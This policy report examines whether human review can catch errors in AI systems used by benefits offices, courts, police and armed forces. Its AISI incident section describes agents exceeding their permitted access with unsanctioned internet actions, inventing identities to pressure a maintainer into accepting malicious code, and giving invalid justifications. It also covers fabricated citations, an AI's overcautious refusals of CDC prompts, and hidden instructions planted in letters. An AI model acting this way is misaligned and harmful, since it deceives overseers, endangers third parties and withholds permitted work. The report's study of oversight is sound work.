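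On tasks that involved only analysis and writing, people averaged 3.52 working alone and 4.34 with a model. Merali also had the models do the same tasks by themselves. The weaker models scored about 3.3 to 3.7, and people using them raised that to about 4.3. The strongest models scored between 5 and 6, some even higher, but people using them still scored about 4.3, so they seem to have made good drafts worse.

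Part of this could be because some participants may have typed vague requests and got poorer drafts than a researcher who pasted in the full task. Merali also graded overall quality and didn't plant errors, so participants may have caught some serious mistakes while making the prose worse. A government might accept that, since a letter that reads slightly less well but no longer refuses the wrong person is an improvement.

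Still, the result casts doubt on the usual assumption that human review can only help. A reviewer can fix many of the errors a weak model makes, but when the model is strong, few changes are needed and those are hard to spot, so most of the changes a mediocre reviewer makes will be unnecessary. Today's models are considerably stronger than those in the experiment, so agencies are probably moving towards the second situation.

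### Teachers and benefit officials

Researchers have rarely tested whether people who decide cases under official rules catch errors in AI-written text. Teachers are a fairly close comparison, since they apply a marking scheme and their decisions affect someone else. In a randomised experiment published in June 2026, teachers reviewed grades that supposedly came from either an AI or a human colleague. They accepted wrongly harsh grades more often when they thought an AI had given them (Dolan, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, 2026). In a benefits office, the equivalent would be an unjustified refusal. Rigissa Megalokonomou, who led the study, said that whether human oversight works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested" (Monash University, *AI blind spot*, 2026).

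In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026), eight adjudicators who decide unemployment benefit claims at Colorado's labour department tried a tool that drafts follow-up questions. If someone says they quit because of unsafe staffing, for example, the adjudicator has to find out what happened and whether the worker complained first. One model suggested topics, a second wrote the questions, and the adjudicator edited them.

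The adjudicators produced 788 sets of questions for 200 old claims, working with the tool in some weeks and without it in others. Six members of the department's quality assurance team and senior management then compared sets for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them.

The tool saved an average of four seconds per claim, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the reviewers saw no overall difference in quality. On simple claims, it let adjudicators quickly confirm that there was little to ask. On complicated ones, adjudicators spent as much time editing the draft as it saved them in writing. This is what we would expect from the policing paper, although the adjudicators here were improving a draft, and nobody measured whether they caught planted errors.

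All eight adjudicators nevertheless called the tool useful, and half thought it saved time. When the reviewers compared the model's unedited questions with those the department had sent in the past, they preferred the model's in 54% of comparisons and the department's in 31%. But they also preferred the questions adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial to the department's old ones, by 56% to 26%. The adjudicators in the trial may have been better than average, or more careful because they had no backlog and knew someone was watching. An agency that compared the tool only with its old records would have credited the software with an improvement that people achieved without it.

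Two adjudicators did benefit. They said the tool often suggested topics they would have missed, and the reviewers strongly preferred their assisted work. Their unassisted questions had been worse than their colleagues', and the tool closed that gap. Two people are too few to base a policy on, but it is plausible that a model helps weaker staff most.

The models were small enough to run on the department's own secure system, so the data never left it. A frontier model might have needed less editing. Magesh and colleagues also think the tool would help more during a surge in claims, when the department has to hire many inexperienced people. That is plausible, but new staff under pressure are also the least likely to notice a bad question.

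### What two British pilots measured

The UK Home Office tested a tool that used a language model to summarise transcripts of asylum interviews for the officials deciding the claims. A missed fact in such a case can lead to someone being sent back to danger. The department's 2025 evaluation found that the tool saved 23 minutes per case, but that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and that fewer than half of the users thought the tool gave them the correct information.

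The Home Office removed the faulty 9% of summaries from the pilot. This protected applicants, but it meant the pilot couldn't test whether officials notice a bad summary. In normal use, 1,000 claims would include about 90 faulty summaries, and nobody would remove them first. An official who reread each transcript to find them would lose much of the 23 minutes saved.

The second tool, Consult, sorts the public's replies to government consultations into themes. A team inside the UK government built it, and the Scottish Government first used it in 2025, on a consultation about cosmetic procedures that received more than 2,000 responses. According to the UK government, the results were nearly identical to those of officials who sorted the replies themselves.

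Later that year, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the work, or about 1.6 seconds per response, so they can't have read every response.

This is probably fine for counting themes. If the tool files 500 of 50,000 responses under the wrong heading at random, the ranking of the main concerns will hardly change, and a sample of a few hundred responses would show roughly how many are misfiled. It works less well for a single unusual reply, such as one from an engineer who explains why a proposed rule would be unsafe. Sorting tends to hide that reply among the others, and a sample will most likely miss it. Asylum claims are more like the engineer's reply than the theme count, because each case has to be right.

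Neither evaluation reported how many of the model's errors officials caught. Time saved, users' opinions and agreement with human sorting are easier to measure, but they provide little evidence of what happens when the model is wrong.

### Three errors that outsiders found

Several public bodies have relied on invented text that a reviewer could have exposed within minutes.

In 2025, the Australian government published a report, for which it had paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000, on the automated system that penalises jobseekers for missing their obligations. The report cited academic publications that don't exist and included a made-up quotation from a judge in the court case that had ended the Robodebt scheme's reliance on income averaging. Deloitte's staff should have checked the references before delivery, and the employment department could have checked them before publication.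 Chris Rudge, a law researcher at the University of Sydney, found the errors after noticing that the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of GPT-4o, and repaid part of its fee. The department said that the recommendations had not changed.

West Midlands Police made a similar mistake in a decision about public safety. In October 2025, officials in Birmingham barred supporters of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. The police intelligence report behind the decision mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. The officers who compiled the report and the senior officers who relied on it should have verified it. The error came out after the ban, when journalists and MPs examined the evidence. Chief Constable Craig Guildford first told MPs that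 the force did not use AI and that the reference to the match came from a web search. In January 2026, he corrected this and said that the source was Microsoft Copilot, and he retired within days.

The invented match was one item in a longer case for the ban, so it may not have decided the outcome. But the chief constable's first answer shows that a sentence from Copilot looks like any other once it is in a police report, and even the head of the force may not know that it needs a different kind of check.

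The third failure happened in US federal courts, where judges sign orders that their staff help to write. In July 2025, Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey withdrew a ruling in a securities case because it contained false quotations and misreported the outcomes of earlier cases. The same month, Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi replaced an order that named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted a state law. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published in October, the judges wrote that an intern of Neals had used ChatGPT and a law clerk of Wingate had used the search tool Perplexity. They also wrote that both drafts had gone out before the usual review.

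Lawyers found the errors in both cases. They had read every line because their clients stood to lose, and they knew the law well enough to recognize the mistakes. Few benefit claimants have someone this motivated and knowledgeable to check a summary for them, and they may never see it themselves. Errors in these summaries are therefore less likely to become public, and the known incidents don't show how common such errors are.

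Wingate told the senator that a second clerk would now review each draft, with a printed copy of every cited case attached. That should stop invented cases, since they have no text to print, but it won't reveal relevant cases that the draft left out.

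## How can a person supervise an agent that takes many actions?

Judge Wingate's second clerk can check a draft order because it has no effect until the judge signs it. An agent changes records, sends letters and moves money as it works, so some of its mistakes take effect before anyone sees them.

Suppose a benefits office pays families extra for each child under 18, and for older children who are still at school. The office gives an agent 2,000 records in which a child turned 18 during the past year. For each record, the agent looks for a form from the school. In 600 cases it finds none, so it ends the extra payment, calculates how much the office has overpaid since the birthday, records a debt, writes to the family and deducts the money from next month's benefit.

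In 150 of those cases, the family did send the form, but nobody has scanned it and it is still in a box in the post room. The agent takes the missing form to mean that the child has left school, and every later step builds on that error. Its arithmetic is correct and its letter explains the debt clearly, so an official who checks the arithmetic and the wording will find nothing wrong.

Small error rates also add up over many steps. If each record takes 12 steps and the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, about 11% of the records, or 227 of the 2,000, will contain at least one mistake. This estimate assumes that the mistakes are independent and that the agent never repairs them. In practice, an agent may fix some mistakes, but it may also repeat one across many records, as it does with the forms.

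Some of the damage is hard to reverse. The office can restore a database entry in seconds, but it can't take back a letter it has sent, and a family that gets its money back a month later may already have missed a rent payment.

Nobody can realistically read everything the agent did. Twelve steps on each of 2,000 records make 24,000 actions. Reading them at ten seconds each would take about 67 hours, and ten seconds is too short to consider what might be in the post room.

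### Where a person can check the agent

The mistake is easiest to catch before the agent starts. If the agent has to submit a plan first, an official will see a line such as "If there is no school form, end the payment". An official who knows about the scanning backlog can correct that line and protect all 150 families, but one who doesn't will probably approve the plan because the rule sounds sensible. The agent may also depart from the plan later.

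The office can also limit the agent's permissions. It might let the agent read school forms and edit the list of children, but not change bank details or delete files. These limits work even when nobody is watching. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, gives an invented example of an agent that installs software patches and can write to files across the system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. In the benefits office, somebody might send a letter with a hidden instruction to change a bank account, which would have no effect if the agent reading it couldn't edit bank details. But the agent needs permission to end payments, so limiting its permissions can't stop it from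 ending the wrong ones.

Alternatively, the agent could prepare the irreversible steps and an official could approve them. The official would then decide 600 cases, which would take 50 hours at five minutes each, instead of reading 24,000 actions. How well this works depends heavily on what the approval screen shows. If it shows only a name, an amount and an "approve" button, the official has no reason to think about post still waiting to be scanned, but a note that the office has only scanned post up to 3 March would provide one.

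A spending limit can reduce the damage from a mistake that nobody has noticed yet. If the average debt is $500, the 600 debts come to $300,000. With a limit of $10,000 a day, the agent would stop after 20 debts, about five of them wrong, and an official could check all 20 before letting it continue. The limit helps little if the office raises it whenever the agent reaches it.

A stop control lets a person halt the agent, but only once they know something is wrong. An agent that processes 2,000 records in four hours will process 125 in the 15 minutes an official might take to notice and react. A sudden stop can also leave a record half changed, for example with the payment ended but no letter sent, so the office needs a way to undo unfinished work.

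Logs mostly help after the run. When the first family complains, the office can search the log for every payment the agent ended because it found no form. This works only if the log includes the agent's reasons and the agent can't edit it. Even such a log can be misleading. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's examples, an attacker takes over a tool that a procurement agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because the actions come from a trusted agent.

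Sampling lets the office find mistakes without waiting for a complaint. If officials fully recheck 100 randomly chosen records out of the 2,000, they will find seven or eight of the 150 mistakes on average, and the chance that they find none is below 0.1%. If only ten records were wrong, they would miss all ten about 60% of the time. Sampling comes too late for families if their letters have already gone out, but the office can avoid this by holding the letters for a day or two.

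### How developers oversee their agents

Software developers were among the first people to supervise agents regularly. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. They asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's run. All 17 used agents at work at least weekly, and 12 used them daily.

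Before handing over a task, some developers set detailed limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete, while others kept the default settings. They then planned the task with the agent, often breaking it into small pieces they could test separately. They rarely watched the agent work, and most of the checking they described came afterwards, when they read the changes and ran tests.

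Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that developers skipped live monitoring because the tasks were small and quick. Intervening also wasn't very effective. One developer said that an agent that has gone wrong "doesn't get back on track" when corrected, so they had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Checking afterwards was laborious too, because whenever the agent fixed one problem, developers felt they had to review all the code again in case it had changed something else.

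To save time, the developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They also skimmed its output and explanations for anything odd. They tended to trust the agent when the technology was unfamiliar, and one felt safer when two agents gave similar answers. Another released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

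Dhanorkar and colleagues see these habits as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That is reasonable for a prototype nobody will depend on, but the habits would work badly in the benefits office. The mistake about the school forms is already in the plan, so an official who compared the results with the plan would find no discrepancy. No quick software test can establish whether a child is still at school.

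The interviews don't show how many errors the shortcuts let through, since the researchers didn't measure anyone's work. The researchers worked at Microsoft, as did 12 of the 17 developers. Most of the developers were experienced programmers at well-resourced companies, so officials with less technical knowledge would probably find the same work harder.

### What approval rates can and can't show

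Many coding agents ask the user to approve each command before they run it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the problem as "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. By summer 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned approval requests off or told the agent not to ask again about commands.

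Nearly all the commands may be harmless, so an approval rate of 97%, like an override rate, doesn't prove that people are careless. The rejected plans suggest that users read plans more closely than single commands. But users may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't show that they catch dangerous plans.

Anthropic also ran an experiment that measured attention more directly. The 1,053 paid testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one approval request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated check did equally well throughout.

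The testers refused only six commands that the automated check let through. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the automated check alone, so the human review added almost nothing.

People might be more careful with their own files than in a test environment where they had nothing to lose. Anthropic was also explaining why it had made the automated check the default, and it didn't report how many harmless commands the check blocked in the experiment. Its evidence from real use also supports the automated check but is weaker. Among sessions its safety systems had already flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

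Still, the experiment gives strong reason not to rely on long runs of approval requests. If officials reviewing the 600 decisions to end payments did as badly as the testers late in a session, they would stop seven or eight of the 150 wrong ones. Officials who know the benefit rules could do much better, but the office would have to test that.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. New users let it run without any approval requests in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each action (in the loop) to watching and stepping in (on the loop). It argues that rules requiring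 approval of every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits".

Anthropic makes money when agents do more work, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The interruptions are also poor evidence of safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may have given it harder tasks that needed more help. Anthropic itself notes that software is unusually easy to test before release, so the same shift might be slower in other fields.

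The study does support having people approve a few selected actions. Only 0.8% of nearly a million actions by Anthropic's customers' agents appeared irreversible, so people could often approve every irreversible step without reviewing the rest. The share would be higher at the benefits office, where 600 letters and 600 deductions make up 5% of the agent's 24,000 actions. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems even when the automated check is on.

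### The AI Security Institute's incident

Human review worked in a July 2026 incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity task that the institute ran 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

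In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several online identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence that the incident caused real-world harm.

The maintainer was in a good position to catch this because they had a specific proposed change to judge, the authority to reject it, and no reason to trust strangers who wanted it approved quickly. The code also couldn't enter the project without approval. An official has similar advantages when reviewing one unusual payment that they can hold until they are satisfied, but not when reviewing the 400th request of the day.

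But the maintainer had no role in AISI's test, and the people who were involved noticed the problem late. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems, and staff shut down all the runs within an hour of the alert. The shutdown worked well once staff knew it was needed, but AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It is now adding some. AISI also acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance narrowly prevented a worse outcome.

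Agents took unsanctioned actions in about 8% of runs, but AISI had deliberately given them internet access and turned off the developers' cybersecurity safeguards, so this figure is not an estimate of how government agents behave in ordinary use. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task appear to have no permitted solution, though similar behaviour occurred in runs without that fault.

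AISI isn't certain whether the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulations and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets weren't real. A reviewer who relies on an agent's own explanation could therefore approve a harmful action because the explanation makes it seem harmless. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) also reports that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, in some respects faster than AISI had expected.

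### What official guidance recommends

In their joint guidance of May 2026, the five countries' cyber agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering simpler solutions, such as removing a pointless step from the process. The benefits office, for example, could start by scanning its post.

By that standard, the office shouldn't let the agent end payments or create debts. The agent could list the records that lack a school form, and perhaps draft reminders for officials to send. A strict reading would also exclude tools like the one VA was developing to index evidence in veterans' folders, because medical records are sensitive even when the task is simple.

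According to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, the guidance recommends that organisations start with lower-risk tasks and give agents more autonomy only as their security controls mature. It also recommends that people keep meaningful oversight of high-impact or irreversible actions.

Australia has a more detailed standard for its own government. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* allows either a human in the loop or a human on the loop. Under the addendum, agencies should monitor agents in real time, have people review the work at key stages, and make sure a person can intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions. They should also document who is accountable and where to send problems. The addendum also calls for agents to keep auditable logs of their reasoning. Given the invalid justifications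 from Mythos 5, agencies should also check what the agent actually did.

The Australian Signals Directorate has since put more emphasis on approval. In July, it recommended human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). In August, after an incident involving an agent, it recommended a human in the loop to "review, approve and monitor agent actions" (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The July wording fits the evidence better. Anthropic's testers did worse as requests accumulated, so an office that asks for approval of every action may get less careful approval of the ones that matter.

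### The dispute over staff cuts

At a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026, two US officials disagreed about keeping a human in the loop, Will reported for FedScoop. Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the Agriculture Department, called the arrangement "untenable" and said that cuts had left the department without the staff and contract support for it. He proposed giving agents minimal privileges and monitoring them continuously instead. He would let them run without a person only if the agency had a very good risk management framework, had analysed its networks, and had a strong buffer zone between its internal systems and the outside world. He also said that vendors would have to get much better at building AI into their tools.

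Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser to the chief information officer at US Customs and Border Protection, defended keeping humans in the loop. Phogat said the security threat from AI is real and compared using AI to giving a gun to a child, because the person who hands over the gun is "still responsible for the consequences".

Phogat is right that an agency can't pass its responsibility to an agent, but making an official responsible for 24,000 actions doesn't give that official the time to check them. Rojas at least recognises the shortage. Rojas's proposal still needs skilled people to set the permissions and respond to alerts, but well-chosen permissions apply to every action, however many the agent takes.

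The proposal suits network security better than benefit decisions. AISI's monitoring detected the agent because the agent was sending data through an anonymity network. An agent that wrongly ends a family's payment uses only its permitted access and produces ordinary network traffic, so neither minimal privileges nor network monitoring would reveal the mistake. Someone who knows the benefit rules has to review the case.

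If the benefits office can't spare 50 hours for the 600 cases, it could let the agent end only as many payments as officials have time to approve properly, and keep paying the other families. The office would overpay some of them for another month or two, but it would also have time to find the box in the post room.

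## What human judgment is required when armed forces use a frontier model?

An armed force can't undo a strike the way a benefits office can repay a family whose money an agent wrongly cut off. The main US rule on autonomous weapons doesn't require a person to approve every strike, and it may not cover a model that only proposes targets. The seven practices in OMB's memo M-25-21 don't apply here, because the memo excludes national security systems.

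### What "appropriate levels" means

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires the armed forces to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate" or use the phrase "human in the loop".

It does define the types of weapon by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, such as one ship or a particular formation of tanks. Once someone has activated an autonomous weapon, it can select and engage targets without further input. Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, meaning that a person, called a human on the loop, can end an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

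Suppose 30 missiles approach a warship within a minute. No officer could consider 30 separate shots in that time, so the ship's defensive guns may choose their own targets. The officer decides when to switch the guns on, limits what they may fire at, and switches them off if a passenger plane comes near. That may well be an appropriate level of human judgment for missile defence, but it would be far too low for an attack on a building in a city, when staff have hours to find out who is inside. The best argument for the vague phrase is that any fixed rule would be wrong for one of these situations.

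The duty also applies mainly to the weapon's design. A weapon can allow an operator to exercise judgment even if the operator exercises none, which is the same gap as in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. The directive does require operators and commanders to take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, and it requires the services to certify that operators have been trained. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended must stop or get more input. But the directive sets no minimum time for a decision and no limit on how many targets one decision may cover.

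The strictest control is a review before anyone uses the weapon. Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are operator-supervised weapons that strike objects such as missiles to defend crewed ships or bases against sudden attacks. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

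Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version, said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the update missed an opportunity to clarify ambiguous wording from 2012. The Pentagon had a diplomatic reason to keep the phrase, which CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, describes as central to the US position in UN talks on autonomous weapons. But because the phrase is ambiguous, an outsider can rarely show that a particular way of using a weapon falls below an "appropriate" level.

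### A model that only proposes targets

A frontier model might read intercepted messages and reports, then rank buildings that a commander could attack, without ever controlling a weapon. Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, so a separate program for sorting intelligence can fall outside it, however much the program influences what the military strikes. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities and unarmed drones.

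If the model is part of a weapon system, the directive probably treats it as semi-autonomous. The definition includes functions that identify possible targets, draw an operator's attention to them and prioritize selected targets, provided the operator controls the selection. The rules on testing and clear displays then apply, but the senior review does not.

Both routes assume that a person makes the important choice. The federal hiring memo makes a similar assumption about officials who read résumés, but it includes a test of whether the official independently reviewed the evidence. Directive 3000.09 has no such test, so an officer who accepts 300 proposals in a row after looking only at the names and coordinates still counts as having selected 300 targets.

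### From data to strike

Suppose an intelligence database lists a building as an ammunition store, based on a report from 2021. In 2024 a charity turned the building into a clinic, and nobody updated the entry. A model now reads thousands of records and proposes the building as a target. Armed forces divide the work differently, but the steps might look like this:

| Step | Who decides | What that person can verify |
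|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Intelligence staff choose what to collect and which entries to update | Whether the entry has a recent source |
| Proposing the target | Nobody; the model ranks the building | Nothing, until someone reads the output |
| Checking the proposal | An analyst accepts or rejects it | The 2021 report, the dates of images, and other databases |
| Planning the attack | Planners choose a weapon, and a lawyer advises | The likely blast area and nearby buildings; the building's use only from the file |
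| Approving the attack | A commander | The summary and advice, plus whatever staff can answer |
| Carrying it out | A pilot or weapon operator | Whether the building matches its description, if they can see it |

The analyst has the best chance of finding the mistake. A program that checks the model's claims against the records would find support for "ammunition store", because the model has a real source for it. A recent satellite photo may not help either, because the roof looks the same as it did in 2021. The analyst would have to look for patients coming and going, or search a list of medical sites.

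After that, everyone works from the same file. The planner can calculate the blast area perfectly, the lawyer can correctly conclude that attacking an ammunition store is lawful, and several people can approve the strike without any of them checking the fact that is wrong. To help catch this, the software could flag every proposed target whose most recent evidence of use is more than, say, 90 days old, and the commander could refuse to approve flagged targets until someone finds newer evidence.

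### What changed in 2026

On 5 June, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), the update should ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, and the Pentagon should review the directive every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. It isn't clear whether the Pentagon met it, so the directive's 2023 wording may be out of date.

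Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid rewrite could endanger US troops and allies. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued for updating the definitions rather than replacing them.

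The Pentagon can change its own directive without congressional approval, which is one reason to put a rule into law. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). The provision was part of a wider set of proposals described in Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

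The defence legislation was still a bill in December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes standards for networked, autonomous weapons that defend against small drones. Kelly's provision would bind the Pentagon only if it is in the text that both houses pass and the president signs. Even then, unless the law defines "authority" over lethal force, the term could mean approving each target or merely ordering a weapon to be switched on.

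### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

The directive left these questions open, but Anthropic tried to settle two of them by contract. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed work such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

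In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered that all Pentagon AI contracts include an "any lawful use" term. At a meeting on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave it three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

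Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), "Department of War" being the administration's name for the Defense Department. Amodei wrote that autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence, but that current frontier models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets by themselves. He also argued that the law on surveillance has fallen behind. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life, so a promise to use Claude lawfully wouldn't prevent such surveillance.

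Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to DW. Even if neither side wanted these uses, they couldn't agree to ban them because they still had to settle who would judge doubtful cases. Suppose analysts buy location data to trace one foreign agent, and the data cover two million Americans. The Pentagon might call this lawful counterintelligence, while Anthropic might call it mass surveillance. Under "all lawful uses", the government's lawyers would decide.

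The Pentagon's best argument is that an unelected company shouldn't be able to stop a lawful military operation. Under Secretary Emil Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, the objection is strong, because a commander can't wait for a vendor's approval during a missile attack. The court found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any part in operational decisions beyond its usage limits, and Anthropic maintains that such decisions belong to the military.

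On 27 February, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. Hegseth announced the supply chain label the same day and formally imposed it the following week. Anthropic sued. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms, but objects to the use of a law against sabotage to punish the company.

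The courts have split, partly because the Pentagon used two laws. In August, the California court set aside the label issued under a law covering sabotage and subversion by an "adversary". On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate label issued under a 2018 law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that this law covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product so that it stops working as the customer needs, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

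On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The lawsuits concern procurement, free speech and fair procedure, so even a final ruling may not settle how much human judgment a strike needs.

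### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes part of the contract. The Pentagon may use the models "for all lawful purposes", but not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

The published clause in OpenAI's contract prohibits less than the company's red line on autonomous weapons. OpenAI lists "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" among its red lines, but the contract prohibits this only where another rule already requires human control. Directive 3000.09 doesn't generally require a person to approve each target.

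OpenAI argues that later policy changes won't weaken the contract, because it refers to the rules as they exist today. The published text gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023, but only in a sentence about testing. The clause on human control mentions "Department policy" without a date. The Pentagon could argue that "Department policy" means whatever its policy is at the time, unless an unpublished part of the contract rules that out.

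The surveillance terms, as amended on 2 March, are clearer. They prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including with purchased personal data, which was one of Amodei's main concerns. Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement to use the service. But the ban covers only intentional surveillance, so it might not apply to the hypothetical case in which analysts tracing one foreigner incidentally collect data on two million Americans.

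Besides the contract, OpenAI relies on running the models only in the cloud, on classifiers that it operates and updates to screen requests, and on staff with security clearances who help oversee the work. Cloud-only use should keep a model from running on a drone that has lost its radio link, but it does much less to control a model that sends a list of proposed targets to an officer or another program.

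### Contracts, safeguards and command

A contract can ban a use that the law still allows, and can do so before anyone is hurt, but the ban is hard to enforce. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its limits. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitoring software can't block anything, so only the customer can act on this request flag. If the Pentagon broke the terms, Anthropic would probably learn of it from a contractor, a whistleblower or the news.

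The best argument for OpenAI's approach is that the company can check requests as they arrive and block some of them, without relying on the customer to report its own breaches. But a classifier that receives only a request to "rank these vehicles by threat" can't determine whether an officer will study the answer or pass it straight to a weapon. Mistaken refusals can also do harm. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government and other companies to fix the problem. A similar refusal during an attack could lead to deaths.

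The appeals court majority was worried about the control developers have through model updates. Anthropic has no remote "kill switch" for Claude, but it shapes how each new version behaves, and the Pentagon will need new versions because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Any company that trains its own models has this influence, and OpenAI also runs the safeguards after deployment. Small Wars Journal reports that NSPM-11 calls for contracts that stop vendors from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval. If the government interprets "degrading" broadly, that could make it risky for a developer to tighten a classifier.

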